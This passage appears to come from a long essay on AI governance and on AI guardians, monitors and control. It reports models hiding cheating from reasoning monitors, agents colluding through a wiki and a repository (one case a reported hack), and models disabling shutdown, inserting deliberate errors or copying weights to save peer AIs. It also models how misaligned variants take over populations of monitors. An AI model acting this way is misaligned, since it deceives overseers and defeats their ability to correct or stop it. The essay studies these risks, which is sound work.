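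| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' control lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company, while the trust's share does not expire. Lichtenberg's share numbers imply that the founders own about a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of that, after which they could win every general vote with about 2 per cent of the stock.

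The trustees' power is indirect. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that, according to the filing, they have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

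It is harder to tell whether the trust could defy the company's owners. AI Lab Watch, an early critic, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found nothing in the certificate of incorporation, as of early October, that let other shareholders override the trust. Any such power would then have to be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz concluded from a later filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

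The employees could therefore protect the trust by refusing, but OpenAI's history shows why it is risky to rely on that. Before OpenAI restructured in 2025, a nonprofit board controlled its business, and in November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Fortune (2026) reports that safety concerns were part of the reason, and that nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it had to take him back within five days. Besides being loyal to Altman, many employees had a financial interest in the outcome, because they were about to sell shares at a high price.

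The public has very little standing in Anthropic's arrangement. Ordinary shareholders can decide a general vote only in unusual cases, such as when most of the founders cannot agree and their share follows the split among Class A votes. Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors who fail to balance the three interests, if together they hold 2 per cent of a listed company's shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People who are harmed but own no shares have no such right. They are worse placed than the League's petitioners, who could at least send a complaint under a fixed procedure.

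Even a shareholder with the right to sue would have trouble proving a breach. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when providing that benefit becomes costly.

### The commitment to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. People in the field compared this to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the sirens. Unlike Ulysses, who could not untie himself, Anthropic could rewrite its policy with its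 own board's approval.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. Mowshowitz finds a similar position in the October filing, in which Anthropic accepts outside evaluators working inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

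The argument is serious, because a pause by one company may change only who builds a dangerous system first. However, a company that paused alone would have fallen behind in 2023 too. By 2026 a pause had become much more likely and would have cost far more. Anthropic had also hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules. OpenAI published a comparable policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, but governments moved more slowly, and no law required all developers to pause together. Whatever weight each reason carried, the promise lasted less than two and a half years, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

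The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The center counted over 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development.

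Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026), though he was not replying to the statement. This wording would allow AI to improve its successors under supervision. Mowshowitz describes self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the filing warns that the company would lose to its rivals without it.

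### Limits that developers agree on together

If one developer cannot usefully stop alone, several could agree to stop at the same point. Altman and Brockman proposed this on 30 November. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They also warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding.

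Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring such limits by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers usually report its logarithm, the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. OpenAI tests its models on private code excluded from their training. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next fragment of code rose from about 37 to 47 per cent.

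Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Accepting that disadvantage was a small example of the signal Walter looks for in a guarantor, because an insincere company would have less reason to accept it.

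Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in response and offered to collaborate, but objected to using loss alone as the limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses.
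- It is easy to game. A developer close to the limit could, for instance, test its model on code that is harder to predict.
- Developers who could not lower the loss further would turn to more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI and 0.8 at Anthropic would mean different things.

Even with a better measure, such an agreement would still need to be enforced. Each developer would hold back because the others did, as German princes tolerated dissenters to protect their fellow believers elsewhere. But a developer cannot see a rival's training run the way a prince could see that a church had been closed. The Rupture Brief finds no outside checks in either OpenAI essay, while Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the companies.

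Companies that stayed out of the agreement would also gain whatever its members gave up, and the members might break competition law by agreeing to hold back their products. A government could deal with both problems within its territory by making the limits compulsory.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If models behaved this way, a developer could still stop them easily after release. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. A rule that people must stay in control also does not specify which people, and a model that obeyed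 Microsoft perfectly would protect everyone else only as far as Microsoft wanted it to.

### What developers can see inside their models

Most of these plans assume that developers can tell what their models are doing. Anthropic has a team that studies the activity inside its models, and on 3 December Jack Lindsey described its new priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team is shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months.

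The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now uses these tools to monitor deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alarm is a good reason to investigate a model, but the absence of one is a much weaker reason to trust it.

A developer can also undermine its own monitoring, because it can alter the model it monitors. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer that trains away every warning sign may therefore be left with a model that is just as dangerous and whose misbehaviour is harder to detect.

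Repeated testing has a similar effect even if nobody intends it. Suppose a test catches an unsafe model 80 per cent of the time. If the developer tests the model up to three times, making small changes after each failure that do not remove the danger, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 49 per cent. The true chance is probably lower, because this calculation assumes that the three results are independent, and a test that catches a flaw once is likely to catch it again. But a company with a release date to meet has a strong reason to retest a model that failed, and much less reason to retest one that passed.

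Evaluators inside the company could record the failed attempts as well as the successful one. They would need the right to publish their findings and a contract that the company could not cancel at will. Serbia and Montenegro expelled the OSCE's monitors in 1993, and a company could do the same to evaluators by withdrawing their access.

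## Other AI systems as guardians

The main argument for AI guardians is that perhaps only a system of similar ability could recognise a superintelligent AI's plan and respond in time. An evaluator with permanent access to a company's models may still not understand what the models are doing, and a superintelligent AI could carry out a plan before a human inspector had finished reading it.

Developers already use a weaker form of this idea. Having one language model check another's output is now a standard method of oversight, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue that if progress continues, safety methods will have to improve about as fast as the AI they are meant to control. Many of the more promising proposals therefore use several AIs.

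But an AI strong enough to protect people could also harm them, so the regress of enforcers arises again. The AI's reason for protecting people matters as much as its ability to do so, and there are three main possible reasons.

| Guardian | Why it would protect people | What could end the protection |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that cares about people | Their welfare is one of its goals | Retraining or competition weakens the goal |
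| Rival AIs that check one another | Each gains from people's work, or loses if another AI seizes what people own | The AIs stop needing people, or agree to share the gains |
| An AI bound by design | It can act only within fixed rules | The rules leave something out, or the AI finds another way to act |

### Competition for people's work

Of these guardians, rival AIs require the weakest assumptions, because they need no goodwill. Thompson's taxing AI had no competitors, but Thompson also models a world with several superintelligent AIs. Each can take whatever it likes from the people in its own area, but nothing from its rivals. If the local AI steals everything, people move part of their production to a rival's area and never bring it back. The local AI can instead skim, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay.

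The AI skims under the same condition that made the taxing AI hold back:

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

*S* is still what the AI gets by taking everything, and *δ* is still its patience. But *s* is now its yearly gain after people have moved, and *T* is its yearly gain from skimming. The AI needs less patience to keep skimming when people can leave more easily. If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and people can move most of their production, so that *s* is 20, the AI skims as long as *δ* is at least 0.5. If people can move only a little and *s* is 50, *δ* has to be at least 0.8.

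The threat of leaving restrains only a ruler who values what people produce, so it would not have stopped the archbishop of Salzburg, who wanted his Protestants gone. Thompson adds that the threat fails if people cannot move, if the AIs collude, or if one AI is much stronger than the rest.

Mohseni calculates how much people could gain from this kind of competition. Several AIs bid to work with people, who can work with only one. *θ* is again the fraction of its full productivity that an AI keeps without people. An AI that wins by leaving people a share *x* of resources gets 1 − *x*, and an AI that loses gets *θ*. The AIs therefore raise their bids until 1 − *x* equals *θ*, which gives people a share of 1 − *θ*.

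When *θ* is 0.6, people can get 0.4. At 0.9 they can get only 0.1, less than the 0.3 they needed in the earlier example, and at 1 they get nothing, however many AIs are bidding. Mohseni also warns that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Thompson's result is compatible with Mohseni's because Thompson assumes that the AIs keep wanting what people make.

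Rival AIs might still protect people after that, to keep each other from growing stronger. If two AIs each hold 35 per cent of resources and people hold 30 per cent, each AI has a strong reason to stop the other from taking all of people's share. But the AIs could split that share equally and end up with 50 per cent each. Neither would fall behind the other, and people would lose everything, much as Kraków lost its independence once its protectors agreed to end it.

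### When misaligned AIs spread

The number of AIs of each type also changes over time. Developers copy, modify and retire their systems, and customers switch between them. Mohseni asks whether AIs that leave something for people would survive this process, using three quantities:

- *x*<sub>a</sub> is the share of resources that an aligned variant leaves to people. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing.
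- *q* is the probability that monitors detect a misaligned variant.
- *σ* is the fraction of its resources that a misaligned variant loses when they do.

Variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant keeps 1 − *x*<sub>a</sub>, and a misaligned one keeps 1 − *σq* on average. Misaligned variants therefore spread whenever the expected sanction, *σq*, is less than *x*<sub>a</sub>. A sanction can be any loss, including being retired by the developer or losing customers.

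If *x*<sub>a</sub> is 0.1 and *σ* is 0.5, monitors have to catch at least 20 per cent of misaligned variants. If aligned variants leave people 0.3 instead, monitors have to catch at least 60 per cent, because a variant that leaves people nothing then has a bigger advantage over aligned ones.

The monitors may themselves be AIs from the same population. Let *z* be the misaligned share of that population, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the detection rate when every monitor is aligned. Misaligned monitors report nothing, so the detection rate falls to *q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *z*). Setting the expected sanction equal to *x*<sub>a</sub> gives a tipping point at

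*z* = 1 − *x*<sub>a</sub>/(*σq*<sub>0</sub>).

Below it misaligned variants die out, and above it they take over. The table keeps *x*<sub>a</sub> at 0.1 and *σ* at 0.5.

| Detection rate with aligned monitors, *q*<sub>0</sub> | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75 per cent misaligned |
| 0.3 | About 33 per cent misaligned |
| 0.2 or less | None, because misaligned variants spread from the start |

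With *q*<sub>0</sub> at 0.8, for example, a population that is 70 per cent misaligned still imposes a sufficient expected sanction of 0.12, but one that is 80 per cent misaligned imposes only 0.08, which is too little.

A population of monitors can suddenly cross even a tipping point of 75 per cent. If four-fifths of the monitors are copies of one model, a single bad update could make all those copies misaligned on the same day. With *q*<sub>0</sub> at 0.3, a bad update to a model that supplied two-fifths of the monitors would be enough.

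Mohseni recommends monitors from outside the population they watch. The detection rate then doesn't fall as misaligned variants spread, and there is no tipping point. But people are the most obvious outsiders, and the case for AI guardians began with the fear that people would miss too many misaligned variants. If people caught only 10 per cent of them in the example, their independence would not help.

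The result also assumes that AIs grow faster when they keep more resources. As long as people decide which models get chips, they can favour the ones that behave well. Mohseni counts this as a sanction and notes that it is more like domestication than natural selection. The danger is greatest once AIs control their own growth.

### Who pays for protecting people

Protection can decline even if every AI cares about people to some degree. If one AI gives people land or energy, every other AI that cares about them benefits without giving anything up. This makes protection a public good, so each AI prefers to leave it to the others. Mohseni shows that, in equilibrium, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has.

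In the volunteer's dilemma, one willing guarantor was enough, but here an AI that volunteers also shrinks relative to the others. In a simplified example, two AIs start with equal resources, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. One always gives people 30 per cent of what it has, and the other gives nothing. People receive 15 per cent of the total at first. After five rounds, the generous AI holds about 14 per cent of the total, and people receive about 4 per cent.

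Mohseni's general result is that if even one AI with resources cares too little about people, the human share falls so far that people are no better off than before AI, or are worse off. A single well-aligned AI is therefore not enough to protect them.

The same reasoning applies to sanctions, because an AI that fights a misaligned rival loses resources while the other aligned AIs benefit. The AIs could agree that each must contribute a fixed share, as taxpayers do, but somebody would still have to collect from those that refused.

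### Collusion

Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean AI systems cooperating in ways people do not want, and note that it can defeat safety schemes that depend on one AI checking another.

They describe a real market in which customers could switch between automated sellers. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that set prices. Where two stations competed, adoption raised margins by 28 per cent. Drivers could still go to the other station, but the algorithms had apparently learned not to undercut each other. These were simple programs, and their owners need not have intended the higher margins. Thompson's AIs might learn to skim more in the same way.

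Language models can also coordinate without anyone arranging it. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an internal software repository as a message board and organised a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that lasted several days. In September, researchers reported that agents that were not supposed to be able to write on the internet had made about 17,000 edits to a public German wiki in May and June, mainly to help each other with their tasks.

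Tan and colleagues then built a small experiment to see what makes this more likely. Copies of one model took the same quiz, and each copy had the answers to only half the questions. The answers were random numbers, so no copy could know them from training. The instructions forbade sharing answers. The copies could all write on a wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so one copy could find another's answer only by guessing the exact title of the page it was on.

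On average, 17 per cent of the missing answers reached a copy that lacked them when there were two copies, and 56 per cent did when there were 128. Copies tend to think of the same titles, so a larger group has more chances of a match.

The results varied widely between models. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13 to 93 per cent across five models. In a separate test of 14 models, more capable models did not collude more. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55 per cent of cases without the rule and never with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever colluded either way. Collusion is therefore not inevitable, but Tan and colleagues do not yet know why the models differ.

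Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the average for groups of each model alone, because the two models tended to choose different page titles. This is a good argument for choosing guardians from different developers. However, cheating in a quiz is very different from colluding against people, and a superintelligent AI could probably find a more reliable way to coordinate than guessing a page's title.

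A guardian also has to be willing to act against another AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that all of them sometimes acted to save another AI from being shut down. Nobody had told them to do this, and they knew only that the other AI existed and how it had behaved towards them. Some put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled the shutdown process or tried to copy the other model's weights to another server. They did so even for AIs they considered uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99 per cent.

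That is the highest rate found in artificial scenarios, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. A milder reluctance to report would still matter. If aligned monitors did not report about half of what they found, *q*<sub>0</sub> in the earlier example would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the tipping point from 75 to 50 per cent.

Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers' possible explanations include patterns learned from human data, a general aversion to harming other agents, and something like "AI solidarity". An aversion to harming anyone might protect people too, whereas solidarity among AIs would make a guardian unreliable when people needed it. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) mentions cases documented by the research organisation METR in which agents gave up their own chance of finishing a task to benefit the group. Such agents would make better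 guardians if people belonged to the group.

### Shared faults

Guardians can also fail together without cooperating. If two monitors each miss 20 per cent of dangerous plans and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent of those plans get past both. As their mistakes overlap more, the second monitor catches fewer of the plans that the first one misses.

| Correlation between the two monitors' errors | Chance that both miss |
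|---|---|
| 0 | 4 per cent |
| 0.26 | 8 per cent |
| 0.36 | 10 per cent |
| 0.77 | 16 per cent |

Researchers have measured correlations of about these sizes, but on different tasks, so the results are only a rough guide to monitoring. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* compared 15 open-weight models using simple detectors that read their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by older models from three developers had an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

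Choosing the most accurate models as monitors may make them more likely to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compared how models rated the same output with and without a label identifying it as their own, and concluded that AI monitors are too lenient toward their own work. Copies of a model that monitor each other might have a similar bias.

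Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90 per cent of the time. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer. Yet on 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, but the gap suggests that a guardian system should investigate when any monitor raises an alarm, even if that means more false alarms.

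Variety among guardians also has a drawback. If five separately designed AIs each have an independent 90 per cent chance of being well aligned, all five are well aligned only 59 per cent of the time. Five copies of one design would all be well aligned 90 per cent of the time, but in the other 10 per cent no guardian would be left to object. A varied group is better at catching a misaligned AI. But in Mohseni's public-good result, one uncaring AI is enough to lower the human share, so a varied group protects people only if its members sanction the AI they catch.

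### Commitments that a machine can check

Rules could bind an AI regardless of its goals if it had no way to act outside them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to bind an AI like this. The approach is meant to work even if the AI tries to cheat, whereas treaty-following AI has to interpret and obey its treaty.

The parties write their agreement in a formal language. The AI then works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls everything the contract covers. Each action goes through three steps:

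1. The AI submits the action with a mathematical proof that it keeps the contract, whatever happens while the action is under way.
2. The Airlock works out for itself what has to be proved, and checks the proof.
3. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the AI gets an error message.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to book a three-night trip for no more than €2,000, in hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The AI tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. Since the booking would break the contract, no valid proof exists and the booking does not go through, even if the Airlock does not detect the AI's motive.

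Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is usually easy, so a simple program can hold a much more capable AI to its commitments. This partly answers the claim that only an equal could restrain a superintelligent AI. The Airlock also blocks breaches instead of punishing them, so nobody has to decide whether enforcement is worthwhile.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold at every moment for any AI, including a malicious one, if seven assumptions are true. Three are that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as designed, and that the Airlock's automatic steps start the contract properly and then keep its terms. The other four are harder to satisfy when the contract is meant to protect people in general.

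| Assumption | Why it is harder when people are the protected party |
|---|---|
| The Airlock's models cover everything an action could cause | A message might persuade someone to do something the models left out |
| Its records describe the world correctly | A superintelligent AI might deceive the people and sensors that supply them |
| The terms are enough to give the protection the parties want | Nobody has a formula for human interests |
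| The AI has no other way to act | An AI that millions of people use is hard to isolate |

The travel contract could go wrong even with perfect enforcement. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that it might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. Similarly, an AI could honour a contract reserving 30 per cent of the world's land for people by leaving them the deserts. For terms that need judgement, the parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, but people would then depend on that model's judgement.

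The proof also covers prohibitions on the AI much better than its continuing duties. A contract can stop an AI from taking a power station, but an AI could comply with most such terms by doing nothing. People who relied on AI for food would need it to keep delivering that food.

Contracts between AIs could even make people less safe. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement may serve its parties while harming outsiders, and that reliable commitments can support harmful cooperation or make threats more believable. For example, two AIs that wanted to divide people's property might hesitate because neither trusted the other to take only half, and a machine-checked contract could remove that doubt.

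The most promising approach may be to limit a very capable AI guardian to a narrow task, such as cutting the power to certain data centres. This would reduce the danger of abuse, but it could not motivate the guardian to act.

### The guardian's interest in people

An AI guardian could plausibly match a superintelligent AI in power and notice things that people would miss. Its interest in people is much harder to establish, and none of the historical guarantees in the comparison held when the guarantor had little interest in them. Rival AIs may have an interest in people only while people are useful to them, as the United States had in the Syrian Kurds only while they were useful.

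An AI trained to care about people might care about something slightly different. Mohseni considers an AI whose care is for a measure of human welfare, such as reported satisfaction. If the AI gives that measure a weight of *α*, and a fraction *ψ* of it tracks real welfare, its effective alignment is

*αψ* / (1 − *α* + *αψ*).

With *α* at 0.9, this is about 0.82 when half of the measure tracks real welfare and about 0.47 when only a tenth does, though the AI might look equally devoted in both cases.

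People would also want to be able to correct a guardian that had gone wrong. Mohseni shows that an AI with its own goals will accept correction only if it cares about people to some degree, and that it must care more the more likely people are to correct it. A guardian that accepted correction only because it was rare might resist if people began correcting it often.

The useful evidence would come from tests in which protecting people conflicts with the guardian's own interests. Researchers could ask it to give up resources, report a copy of itself, or refuse a share of what another AI planned to take. They would have to repeat the tests after each round of retraining and with models that no longer needed anything from people, and check whether the guardian had recognised that it was being tested.

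The peer-preservation experiments are a fairly close test of whether one AI would protect people from another, because a model had to choose between following people's instructions and saving another AI. All eight models sometimes saved the AI. In a closer test, the other AI would be a danger to people, because a model that disobeys an order to shut down a harmless AI might still report one that was about to hurt someone.
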